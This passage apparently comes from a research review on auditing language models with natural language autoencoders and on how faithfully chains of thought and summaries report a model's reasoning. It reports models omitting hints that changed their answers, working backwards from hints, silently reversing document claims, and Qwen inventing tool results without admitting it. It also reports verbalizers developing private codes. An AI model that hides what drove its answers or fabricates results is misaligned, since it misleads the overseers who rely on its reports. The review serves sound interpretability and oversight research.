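Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents to see which kinds of claims were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims that named someone or something, or gave details such as a quotation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports rates of 64 percent for themes, 28 percent for names and 24 percent for details. Most of the false claims were still related to the text.

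This is the main reason auditors read NLA descriptions for themes. But part of the difference probably arises because broad claims are more likely to be right even when they are guesses. "The text concerns historical records", for example, is true of many more documents than "the text mentions King Jungjong". Checking the same claims against other documents would show how often they are right by chance.

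The researchers also generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text. Claims in the final description that had appeared in earlier ones were more likely to be true. Repetition is therefore a useful sign, but it has the same weakness as agreement between repeated answers. The ten activations come from neighbouring tokens, and the same verbalizer describes them all. If it tends to name the most famous king of any dynasty it detects, it may repeat that error in all ten descriptions.

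In another test, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the rebuild became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. So the training objective favours true claims to some extent, but the results were too noisy to identify which claims in a particular description were false. All these checks concerned claims about what the text said, and the researchers could not check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way.

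### Flipping one claim at a time

Deleting a claim removes its topic along with its content. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) instead replaces the content with a false alternative and leaves the rest of the description unchanged. For example, "a football match in 1998" might become "a football match in 1994". If the verbalizer read the year from the activation and the reconstructor uses it, the rebuilt activation should match the original less closely after the swap.

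Dingeto measures the quality of a rebuild as

r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

where cos(ĥ, h) is 1 if the two activations point in the same direction, and the floor is its average value when the rebuilt activation is compared with the wrong original. A score of 0 is therefore chance and 1 is perfect. On ordinary web text, Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. Dingeto then flipped 1,517 specific claims that a language model had picked out as salient. Only 2.1 percent of the flips lowered the score by more than 0.05. The figure was 4.2 percent with a threshold of 0.02, and 1.6 percent with a threshold of 0.10.

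The flips have to be precise. One editor model Dingeto tried made a clean change only 68 percent of the time and also rewrote nearby text in the other cases. These extra edits made about seven times as many claims appear to matter. The editor used for the final figures made clean changes 99 percent of the time.

Two percent is still a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is insensitive. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 percent of the time. If the flips miss real dependence equally often, the true figure would be nearer 7 or 8 percent, though this correction is very rough. NLAs also repeat claims in their explanations. The description of the carrot couplet mentioned a rabbit many times, so changing one mention would have left the others to guide the reconstructor.

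Repetition may also explain why *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In that paper, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description at once lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while replacing the topics and style but keeping the names lowered it by only 0.072. In one description, Bing Maps became Stripe Payment and Redmond became Austin, and the reconstruction became much worse. If only Redmond had changed, Bing Maps would still have suggested Microsoft. About 90 percent of the specific claims in these descriptions had no support in the text, so false names apparently conveyed much of the information about the subject.

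Dingeto also checked whether the activations contained the details that the released NLA got wrong. Simple classifiers could recover specific facts from a single activation only about 6 percent of the time after correcting for chance, compared with 18 percent for the general meaning. A more powerful method might recover more. But if most of the details are missing at that layer, the verbalizer can't report them accurately, and its training does little to discourage it from including such details anyway.

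### False words that the reconstructor relies on

In the released NLA, changing a single false detail usually made no difference. Dingeto also trained small NLAs in which false words mattered a great deal. The target models were small and had been trained on 120,000 stories that followed a template. Each story gave a character's name, a place and an object, and later an activity and something the character finds. Dingeto took the activation from the middle of the story, when the target had processed the first three facts but had no information about the other two.

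In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA described her at a market with a mirror, and added that she goes on to paint and finds a shell. The activation rebuilt from this description scored 0.94. Changing the correct word, "Mia", lowered the score by only 0.01, but changing "market" lowered it by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11 and "paint" by 0.14.

Dingeto calls this kind of wording a private code. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, "market" can come to signal a forest, or anything else that helps rebuild the activation. The activation couldn't have contained Mia's later activity, so "paint" must have signaled something else.

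To confirm that these were conventions between two particular models, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. For the facts that the NLA had expressed in code, the share of flips that affected the rebuild fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent. True claims kept their effect, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor. All five NLAs that Dingeto trained in the standard way on these stories developed codes.

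A private code counts as reporting because it changes with the target's state. But it is unfaithful, and a reader who takes its words literally will be wrong about that state.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by shuffling the points in each description, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. None of this lowered FVE much, so the reconstructor wasn't relying on exact wording or order. But a false word that always stands for the same thing would survive translation, as "market" would if "Mia is at the market" were translated into French. Testing for this kind of code requires an independent reconstructor. The codes may also develop more easily with Dingeto's tiny vocabulary and rigid template than in an NLA that describes ordinary text.

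### Useful descriptions full of unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues measured separately how useful, well supported and well written NLA descriptions are. Besides the judge that answers questions from the description alone, they used two others. One compares the description with the text and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The other sees only the description and counts faults such as unfinished sentences and repetition. All three judges are the same DeepSeek model, given different instructions and material.

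The table shows percentages for the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released. The classification questions covered properties such as topic, sentiment and tense. In the continuation task, the judge had to pick the real next 32 tokens from ten candidates.

| Target model | Classification correct | Continuation correct | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
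| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

A judge could nearly always tell what came next from a description, even though more than three quarters of its claims had no support in the text. The topic and the last few words, which NLAs tend to get right, were probably often enough.

The comparison between the right description and one of a closely related text is harder to pass on topic alone. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs for three open models, the gap between the right and wrong descriptions grew quickly, from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). Most of this growth came from the wrong description misleading the judge more. The advantage of the right description over no description rose from 0.19–0.29 nats to 0.31–0.49. This advantage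 could not exceed 0.69 nats, because the judge was choosing between two answers and was at chance without a description.

As these NLAs got better at rebuilding activations, an index that combined unsupported claims with writing faults rose. Its correlation with FVE was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. Each correlation compares successive stages of a single training run, and anything that rose steadily during training would correlate with FVE, so the correlations don't show that better rebuilding causes false claims. Still, the trend agrees with the fall in plausible claims from 21 to 7.6 percent in the other team's Qwen NLA. Both results are worse than the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for Claude, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

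A claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation, as with the royal chronicle in the example about Korean records. It can also be partly right. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA gave it as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The text contradicts all three names, but two of the surnames resemble "Grizzell", so the verbalizer may have picked up part of the spelling and invented the rest.

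The judge also skipped predictions about later text and claims about the target's hidden computation, so the figures in the table don't measure how often an NLA is wrong when it reports that a model suspects a test or wants to mislead a grader.

### What the squared error leaves out

Lek and colleagues also found that the training objective can give a description no credit for something true and informative. Suppose both the original activation h and the reconstructor's guess u have length 1. The squared distance between them is then 2 − 2h·u. Many different activations could lead to the same description z, and μ(z) is their average. The best guess points in the direction of μ(z), which gives an expected error of

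2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The best possible score therefore depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. For example, if an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west cancel out, so their average is zero. The expected error is 2, the same as with no description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for being informative.

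This argument explains why an NLA might omit something true, but not why it would add something false. Real activations also contain thousands of numbers and will rarely cancel exactly, though partial cancellation would still reduce the reward.

Bazzani and Mossing found signs of omission in practice. As training went on, their NLAs became less likely to mention a plausible technique for the maths problem the target was solving, and worse at revealing when a text was written, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers suggest that information that helps the reconstructor more may replace information that helps an auditor.

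Lek and colleagues' solution, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation along with the description:

x = ah + bε, where a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of the activation survives. The reconstructor has to separate the activation from the noise. Suppose the noisy version points roughly north-east. Without a description, north and east are about equally likely. With the description "east or west", the answer is clearly east, so the description is now rewarded. Averaged over many noise levels, its reward in this example rises by about 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is exactly the amount of information it gives the reader.

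Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 83.7 to 71.9 percent for Qwen, from 77.8 to 60.8 percent for Gemma and from 81.3 to 72.8 percent for Apertus, an open Swiss model. It also reduced writing faults by more than a third, and the descriptions remained about as useful, but most claims were still unsupported or contradicted. Ordinary training made the descriptions worse than they were at the warm start, and Flow-NLA mainly prevented that decline. Lek and colleagues also changed how they updated the reconstructor and used it for scoring, so the new objective may not account for all of the improvement. They acknowledge that it still rewards whatever makes the activation easier to predict, including unsupported wording.

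### Rewarding claims that match the text

A more obvious remedy is to reward true claims directly. After 500 rounds of ordinary training, Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 50 more rounds with an added reward for accuracy, which Claude Opus 4.8 scored from 1 to 9 by comparing each description with the text and four sampled continuations. This substantially increased the share of correct claims about the text.

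When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague. One source text was about a Korean language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA placed the event at both Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the penalised one wrote "likely university setting". Bazzani and Mossing count this as a failure because the descriptions contained fewer false claims but were no more informative. But if the activation contains only the idea of a university, the vague description is the better report.

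*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* tests a version that takes less compute and needs no judge. It rewards the verbalizer according to the share of names and numbers in its description that also appear in the text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12 to 42 percent, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. The false names were therefore not needed to rebuild the activation, since true ones worked as well. The experiment covered only one model, and the reward counts only exact matches.

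Both rewards encourage text inversion. An NLA can satisfy the exact-match reward by recovering words from the text, which an auditor can already read. Neither reward favours privileged information. Opus is told not to reward or penalise claims about the model's inner state, and the exact-match reward penalises an NLA for naming something the target represented internally that wasn't in the text. The loss of sensitivity to added concepts described earlier followed Bazzani and Mossing's extra training.

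### Training the target to keep content readable

Dingeto argues for changing the target instead of the verbalizer. When the verbalizer was rewarded for claims that the rebuild depends on, it changed only how it put its sentences together. Having a judge choose the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the rate of false claims only from 75 to 69 percent.

Dingeto's method, RECAP, attaches simple classifiers to one of the target's layers during training. Each classifier must predict a chosen fact from the activations, such as whether a particular word appeared recently. Its error, multiplied by a weight w, is added to the target's usual loss for predicting the next word:

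total loss = language loss + w × classifier loss

The target therefore learns to keep those facts in a form that a simple classifier can read. In the template stories, new NLAs trained on these targets got the chosen facts right almost every time, with either reconstructor, and the private codes disappeared. The target's language loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. New classifiers could detect the 64 chosen words very reliably, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. But only 44 percent of the NLA's claims that one of these words had appeared were correct, compared with 6 percent without RECAP. The verbalizer was therefore still wrong more than half the time about information that a simple classifier could detect. The classifiers were also good at spotting the NLA's false claims, even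 when Dingeto chose false words to keep the reconstruction score high.

RECAP helps only with facts that developers choose in advance and train the target on. When training continued without the classifiers, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps, although using them on every tenth step preserved much of it. RECAP ensures only that the target stores the information. Altering the chosen content in Pythia's activations barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model wasn't necessarily using that content.

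A verbalizer is also less necessary once a classifier can answer the question. NLAs are appealing because they might mention something nobody thought to look for, such as the Russian in an English conversation, and RECAP can't prepare a target for that.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Even if every claim about the text were true, an NLA could still be wrong about what the target was doing with it. Šekrst and Geld argue that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

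1. An explanation of an activation is faithful if the role it gives the activation is the role the activation actually plays in producing the output.
2. To rebuild an activation, a description only has to identify which activation it is.
3. A description can identify an activation while saying nothing, or something false, about its role.
4. A successful rebuild therefore doesn't show that the explanation is faithful.

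Suppose an NLA explains an activation with two claims, that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would then change the score only to the extent that the new words move the rebuilt activation. If they hardly move it, the false explanation scores about as well as the true one.

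The first premise defines faithfulness more strictly than this report has, but the definition fits what auditors want to know. The second follows from the loss, which compares two activations and doesn't measure what the target does next. The third is the most open to dispute. Šekrst and Geld illustrate it with "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". Both phrases identify Texas, but only the first indicates how a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas gets to Austin. They admit that this is a simplification, because the two phrases wouldn't produce identical rebuilds of a real activation.

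Even so, naming the wrong purpose should usually make the rebuild worse. The reconstructor began as a copy of the target, and the paraphrasing tests suggest that it responds to the meaning of a description. A model that is softening bad news is presumably in a different state from one that is estimating someone's social class. Words about roles can affect the rebuild, as the edit from "reward" to "penalty" showed.

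Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can change the rebuilt activation, but say that the score measures only that change. The target's behaviour after steering, not the score, tested the claim about the reward. They also cite the deletion experiment. If the score measured truth, they argue, all false claims should be equally useless, yet those related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. A claim's usefulness depended on how close it came to the right activation.

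A good rebuild can still be some evidence for an explanation, because closeness and truth often go together. It isn't proof, but this argument can't show how often NLAs are wrong about an activation's role. The deletions, Dingeto's flips and Lek and colleagues' judge don't show that either, because they all dealt with what the text said.

Auditors check descriptions by other means, but Šekrst and Geld also object that this is hardest to do in the most important cases. An auditor can look for badly translated training data, but has no independent record of whether a model was hiding an objective.

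One proposal is for NLAs to list claims about an activation's role separately from the words that identify it. Auditors would then edit each of these claims and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and the auditor should mark it as unverified. If it does, the auditor can steer the target model with the difference between the two rebuilt activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

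Even then, the added vector might only be acting like a new instruction, as in the reward experiment. Subtracting from the target's activation would be a better test than adding to it. If the NLA's explanation is that the model is softening bad news, the auditor could subtract the part of the activation that corresponds to it and see whether the reply becomes blunter. Subtracting a random vector of the same size, and one built from the false claim about social class, would show whether any disturbance makes the reply blunter.

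## Accounts of how another model reached its answer

When an NLA describes a model as softening bad news, it gives one purpose for one activation. People who ask why a model gave an answer usually also want to know what steps it took, in what order, and what made it choose that answer over another. Such an account is easy to invent, because anyone who knows the question and the answer can work out sensible steps between them. Those steps may even be correct without being the ones the target model took.

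### Mathematics with no written working

A model that must answer a problem at once has to do any reasoning in its activations. Bazzani and Mossing base a test of NLAs on this and describe it as similar to one by Hu and Greenblatt (2026). Hu and Greenblatt used about 900 competition problems, two thirds from American middle schools and the rest from Hungarian high schools. Three open models had to answer immediately, and each model's NLA described the activation at the last token before the answer. The NLA received neither the problem nor the answer. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded whether each description revealed the answer, the method, the intermediate values and a coherent line of reasoning.

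A few descriptions were impressive. Gemma-3-27B answered 2 when asked for the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), and the NLA's description included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the answer.

Most of the descriptions were much worse. Gemma solved only 15 percent of the problems and Llama-3.3-70B 18 percent, so the researchers concentrated on the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45. Even for these, the descriptions rarely contained coherent reasoning and didn't reliably predict the model's answer. Many listed irrelevant methods and numbers alongside the relevant ones. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers in the whole set, and only two of the descriptions of those answers clearly suggested a mistake that would have produced the answer.

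The good descriptions may not be reports either. The verbalizer could recover the problem's topic and likely answer from the activation, then make up the steps between them. One problem asked for the remainder when the 100th Fibonacci number is divided by 4. The description included the fact that these remainders repeat every six terms, which leads to the correct answer, 3. Gemma answered 2. It may have used this method and made an error at the last step, or the verbalizer may have supplied the textbook method itself.

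A model's activations can also contain a method that the model doesn't use. When asked how many diagonals an octagon has, Gemma correctly answered 20, and the description included the general formula, n(n − 3)/2. But Gemma may have memorised the answer and recalled the formula along with it.

Some evidence suggests that the verbalizer doesn't invent everything it reports. Its descriptions usually didn't preserve the problem's exact numbers, and without them it couldn't calculate intermediate values, so the correct ones it reported may have come from the target model. However, the verbalizer may recover more of the problem than it writes down.

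Hu and Greenblatt tested whether the explanation in their best case was invented. The problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite, meaning not prime. The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. According to the NLA, Gemma was searching for the smallest pseudoprime, or Carmichael number, a composite number that passes a common test for primes. The smallest Carmichael number is 561. When the researchers edited the description to refer to powers of two with composite neighbours and steered Gemma with the resulting change, Gemma gave the correct answer.

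This is weaker evidence than it looks that the NLA had found the mistake. Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, without the description, and Gemma mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts when told to make up a description from the same information. Steering also worked almost as well with unrelated vectors. On 65 problems that seemed suitable for steering, a vector made from the problem's own description corrected 11 answers, and one taken from a random other problem corrected 10. The vectors mostly pointed in different directions, so they probably didn't share a general instruction to avoid mistakes. Apparently almost any disturbance could lead Gemma to the right answer. Without the unrelated vectors for comparison, each of the 11 corrections would have seemed to confirm the NLA's account.

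The researchers also had Opus guess the causes of Gemma's errors with and without the descriptions. In 61 percent of pairs, all three judges said the two guesses were definitely the same. So for most errors, the description either repeated what Opus could already guess or was too muddled to change its guess. Descriptions invented from the problem and the answer also worked about as well as the real ones for rebuilding the activation.

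An activation oracle for Qwen3-8B did somewhat better than the NLAs, mainly because its answers were less cluttered, but its fabrications were also more fluent. Given the activations for the words of the problem, it wrote out a solution even when the target had got the problem completely wrong. At other times it gave a coherent solution to a different problem, occasionally one with the same final answer. The target can't have taken those steps, but some of them still fooled the graders.

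Bazzani and Mossing's version uses 4,913 problems and Qwen3-8B. The NLA generates five descriptions for each problem, and a judge given the problem and answer counts a success if any description contains a plausible technique. An invented technique can pass, so the score should be compared with a baseline from descriptions a model made up without access to the activation. A mismatched trial would be better, but it would require two copies of a target that reach the same answers by different methods. This is hard to arrange because researchers can't easily confirm which method a model uses internally.

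### Reasoning that leaves out what changed the answer

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. If this text leaves out a cause of the answer, another model explaining that answer can only guess at the cause.

Researchers usually look for such omissions by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with the same six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The earlier figures don't hold for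 reasoning models in general, but even the best model failed to acknowledge about one in ten of the hints that changed its answer.

An explainer that reads only the final answer may miss far more than one that reads the chain of thought. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. Answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning before them, so the models may also have left the hint out for brevity.

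Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint and where it appears. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6 percent of the time, but mentioned helpful hints less than 2 percent of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) describes a test of 15 open-weight models in which the same preference appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When the preference came from the tool, all 15 were less likely to say they were following it and more likely to follow it silently. The researchers note that adapting an answer to a preference may take little reasoning, so the models may have treated the written text as an optional report. The text may be more reliable on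 problems the models can solve only by writing out the steps.

Some influences on a model's answer leave almost no mark on the text. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models to judge people's accounts of moral disputes, and suggested that the person giving the account was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 62.5 percent in a DeepSeek model and from 76.2 to 72.6 percent in a Gemma model. The DeepSeek model explicitly acknowledged the suggestion in 113 of 500 responses, and the Gemma model in only 4 of 500. The other responses can't all be counted as omissions, because the suggestion may not have affected some of them. But when Im and colleagues traced the influence inside the models, they found that a substantial part of it passed through the words of the question and also through punctuation,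 line breaks and indentation, where a narrator reading the transcript has no reason to look for a cause.

The written steps can also reverse cause and effect. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model's working included the intermediate value 0.8, but an analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because it led to 4. A narrator who accurately summarised the steps as 0.8 and then 4 would therefore get cause and effect backwards.

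In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving something out isn't the same as being unfaithful, since any short text has to omit most of what affected an answer. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. They also warn against counting keywords, because a model may mention a hint only while checking an answer it has already reached. This warning applies to Young's comparison of reasoning and answers. Their objection defends the reasoning model better than it defends a narrator, because a narrator who writes "the model chose B because" presents what may be only some of the causes as the explanation.

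### Summaries that may supply their own steps

Many users never see the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that, in May 2026, OpenAI's reasoning models provided only summaries, while Anthropic's options included the full text and a model-written summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the hidden reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the summary, and that one summary covered only the formatting of the answer. It also reports that half of 18 Claude Opus 4.8 traces stated the answer before deriving it. If a summary of such a trace gives the derivation first, the answer will seem to have come from the derivation.

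Some summarizers leave out failed attempts because their instructions tell them to. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) turned reasoning into short guides that other models could reuse, and told the summarizer to "Remove failed or irrelevant attempts". This makes sense for a guide, but a reader who took the guide as a record of the reasoning would think the model had gone straight to the solution. In *MEMENTO* (2026), where a model has to continue from summaries of its earlier reasoning, the instructions tell the summarizer to keep important rejected attempts. They also forbid it to "derive new values, repair mistakes, or re-solve the problem", apparently because the designers expected that it might.

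A model can write a convincing account of how another model reached its answer without access to that model's reasoning. In *RECAST* (2026), a model receives a question and another model's complete answer, then writes reasoning for it in the first person. The model is instructed to identify the task, choose a strategy, derive the result and verify it, without announcing the answer halfway through. If the text is too short, the model is prompted again to add omitted derivations and alternatives. The model invents its account of the hidden steps, so the text would make a good no-access baseline for a narrator that claims to summarise the real reasoning.

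An authorship test for that narrator would keep the question and answer fixed and change the steps between them. Suppose a shop takes 25 percent off an £80 coat, then 10 percent off the reduced price. Most people would calculate £60 and then £54. A researcher could give the narrator several versions of the reasoning, all ending in £54.

| What the reasoning contains | A reporting narrator writes | An authoring narrator writes |
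|---|---|---|
| £80 becomes £60, then £54 | £60, then £54 | £60, then £54 |
| 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, and 0.675 × £80 = £54 | One combined reduction | £60, then £54 |
| Only the answer, £54 | No working given | £60, then £54 |
| Discounts added to make 35 percent, giving £52, then an unexplained £54 | The wrong sum and the unexplained change | £60, then £54 |

The number 60 appears only in the first version, so a narrator that mentions £60 when describing any other version must have added it. A narrator that leaves out the intermediate steps has compressed the reasoning without inventing anything, so the researcher should count omissions separately. Testing a model that sees only the question and the answer would show how strongly people and models expect the £60 step.

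Nobody appears to have published this test on summaries of reasoning. The closest experiments on reasoning steps test the model that did the reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the model's answer changed. Their method could help choose steps for the narrator test, because inventing a step that decided the answer is more serious than inventing one that made no difference.

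Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, ran a very similar test on summaries of documents. They prepared 940 pairs of short reports, each presenting a claim as the finding of a large study. The reports in a pair had the same structure and style, but one claim agreed with what models generally believe and the other contradicted it. Their measure is the difference in how often a model summarised the two faithfully:

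FaithGap = FaithRate(agreeing claim) − FaithRate(contradicting claim)

Claims that agree with the summarizer's beliefs work like matched trials, and claims that contradict them work like mismatched trials. Every alignment-trained model had a positive gap between the two, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The gap nearly disappeared on political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where the models had no firm beliefs. This is the expected pattern if the summarizer's beliefs were replacing the document's content.

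Some failures were refusals rather than inventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety-related topics it refused to summarise 46.6 percent of the contradicting reports and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3 percent. When a model refuses, the reader at least knows that something is missing. The open model Tulu-3 70B reversed 6.2 percent of such claims without warning before it was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and 46.9 percent afterwards. Telling models to be faithful helped most of them but made five of fifteen worse.

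These reports were deliberately authoritative. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, Zahraei and colleagues found only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses, and the models mostly softened the claims instead. The effect was also smaller for facts and mathematics than for safety, with average gaps of 9.5 and 30.6 points when the open models had to state the document's conclusion in one sentence.

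A model narrating another model's reasoning might do even better, since chains of thought often contain mistakes and the narrator may expect them. It might also do worse, because it can infer from the final answer what the steps should have been. The document experiment doesn't settle which is more likely, but it shows that models sometimes replace text in front of them with what they believe.

### What the model would have done without the hint

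Even a perfect summary of the reasoning wouldn't reveal whether a hint caused the answer, because that depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether NLAs could help. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last.

They then repeated the last question without the misleading mark. They counted Qwen as influenced if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and as not influenced if it gave the same wrong answer either way. Qwen answered five times in each condition, and they kept only questions on which at least four answers agreed. This left 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. Claude Opus 4.8 read the NLA's description of the activation at the last black square and estimated the probability that the mark had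 influenced Qwen.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used a similar set of questions to test whether an NLA could tell if the square marked correct or incorrect answers. An explainer can do that by recovering the text. In Bazzani and Mossing's version, the text contains a misleading mark whether or not it influenced Qwen, so recovering the mark doesn't show whether the mark influenced Qwen.

The test has two weaknesses as a test of explanations. Opus saw 48 other descriptions labelled as influenced or not, so it could learn to separate the groups by wording, even if no description stated a cause. Also, a wrong answer in the second group didn't have to be the marked option, so a description that conveyed which option Qwen was leaning towards could help Opus without revealing anything about the mark's influence.

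The results on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and the better NLA designs didn't raise them either, in line with the CHIVE result.

Bazzani and Mossing had more success with a simpler question about where an answer came from. They gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts with no fabrication, only about 1 percent of descriptions suggested any. But the transcript shows that the tool had failed, so the verbalizer could have recovered the failure from the activations and inferred the fabrication on its own.

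### A model explaining itself and an outsider explaining it

A model might be the best explainer of its own reasoning. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested this by training different models to explain the same target. In one task, the target, Qwen3-8B, answered multiple-choice questions containing a line such as "Hint: A". The explainers had to predict whether removing the hint would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and what the new answer would be. The researchers knew the actual outcomes because they had run the questions with and without the hint.

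After training, a copy of Qwen got both parts right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Without this training, Qwen got both right 8.9 percent of the time. It predicted a change in 8.6 percent of cases, although the hint mattered in about half. Models explain this kind of influence poorly by default, but they can learn to explain it, and they learn to do so better for themselves than for other models.

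In a second task, the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations with ones from a different sentence, and the explainers predicted how Qwen's output would change. Qwen scored 64.0 percent and Llama 54.1 percent. When the explainers instead described features inside Llama-3.1-8B, a judge scored Llama's descriptions at 76 out of 100 and Qwen's at 70. This reversal suggests that Qwen wasn't simply better at learning such tasks. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, also did worse than the 8B model at describing the 8B model's features.

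However, Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative, explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as that model explained itself. The 70B model improved when the researchers first trained a conversion between its activations and the target's. Its score on whole activations from ordinary text rose from 12.6 to 33.8, compared with 49.7 for the 8B model. Much of a model's advantage in explaining itself therefore seems to come from how similarly the explainer and target represent things.

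The hint result has another explanation that doesn't involve reading the target's state. A copy of Qwen can predict how Qwen would answer without the hint by working out how it would answer itself. Singh and colleagues discuss this possibility for an earlier experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, in which models learned to predict their own behaviour better than outsiders with the same information. Singh and colleagues count such self-simulation as privileged access, because the model uses internal states that an outsider lacks. But in Li, Guo and colleagues' experiment, the explainer was a separate copy. If someone retrained only the target to ignore hints and the explainer's predictions stayed the same, the explainer would be authoring, like the text-only copy that Bauer and colleagues trained.

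Researchers could easily run that check. The activation task is better evidence of reporting, because the explainer received the activations that the researchers inserted into the target.

Singh and colleagues also found that a simple classifier with very little information can match a model's apparent knowledge of itself. In an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, a model was given a claim that contradicted a fact it had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured the strength of each belief inside the model, sorted the results into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Llama-3-70B was right 46 percent of the time for the learned fact and 54 percent for the contradicting claim. The classifier scored 50 and 55 percent using only the model's initial representations of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome". Singh and colleagues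 suspect that it was detecting something as simple as how common the names are.

As a second condition for introspection in a strong sense, they require the model to represent something about its own states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation gets too large would detect many alterations without any self-monitoring. An auditor doesn't need the second condition, because such a rule still reports something real about the activations.

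An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues cite, has stronger controls. The researchers trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors, and the models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have inferred them from general knowledge about how people or models make such choices. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored the weights as facts about themselves, without observing their own decisions as they made them.

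## Accounts of what a user meant but did not say

Researchers cannot copy activations from a person who types "make this shorter", or retrain that person to want something else. Besides the user's words, the model may receive data on some of their behaviour and, in a few systems, a recording from the body. The intent can also be vaguer than a secret word. Someone may want a text shortened without having thought about why, until the model suggests that it has to fit on a slide. If they agree, the model may have described a wish they already had or given them a new one. The account can be a report only if the intent came first, so researchers need a record of the intent from before the model answers.

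### Giving people private goals

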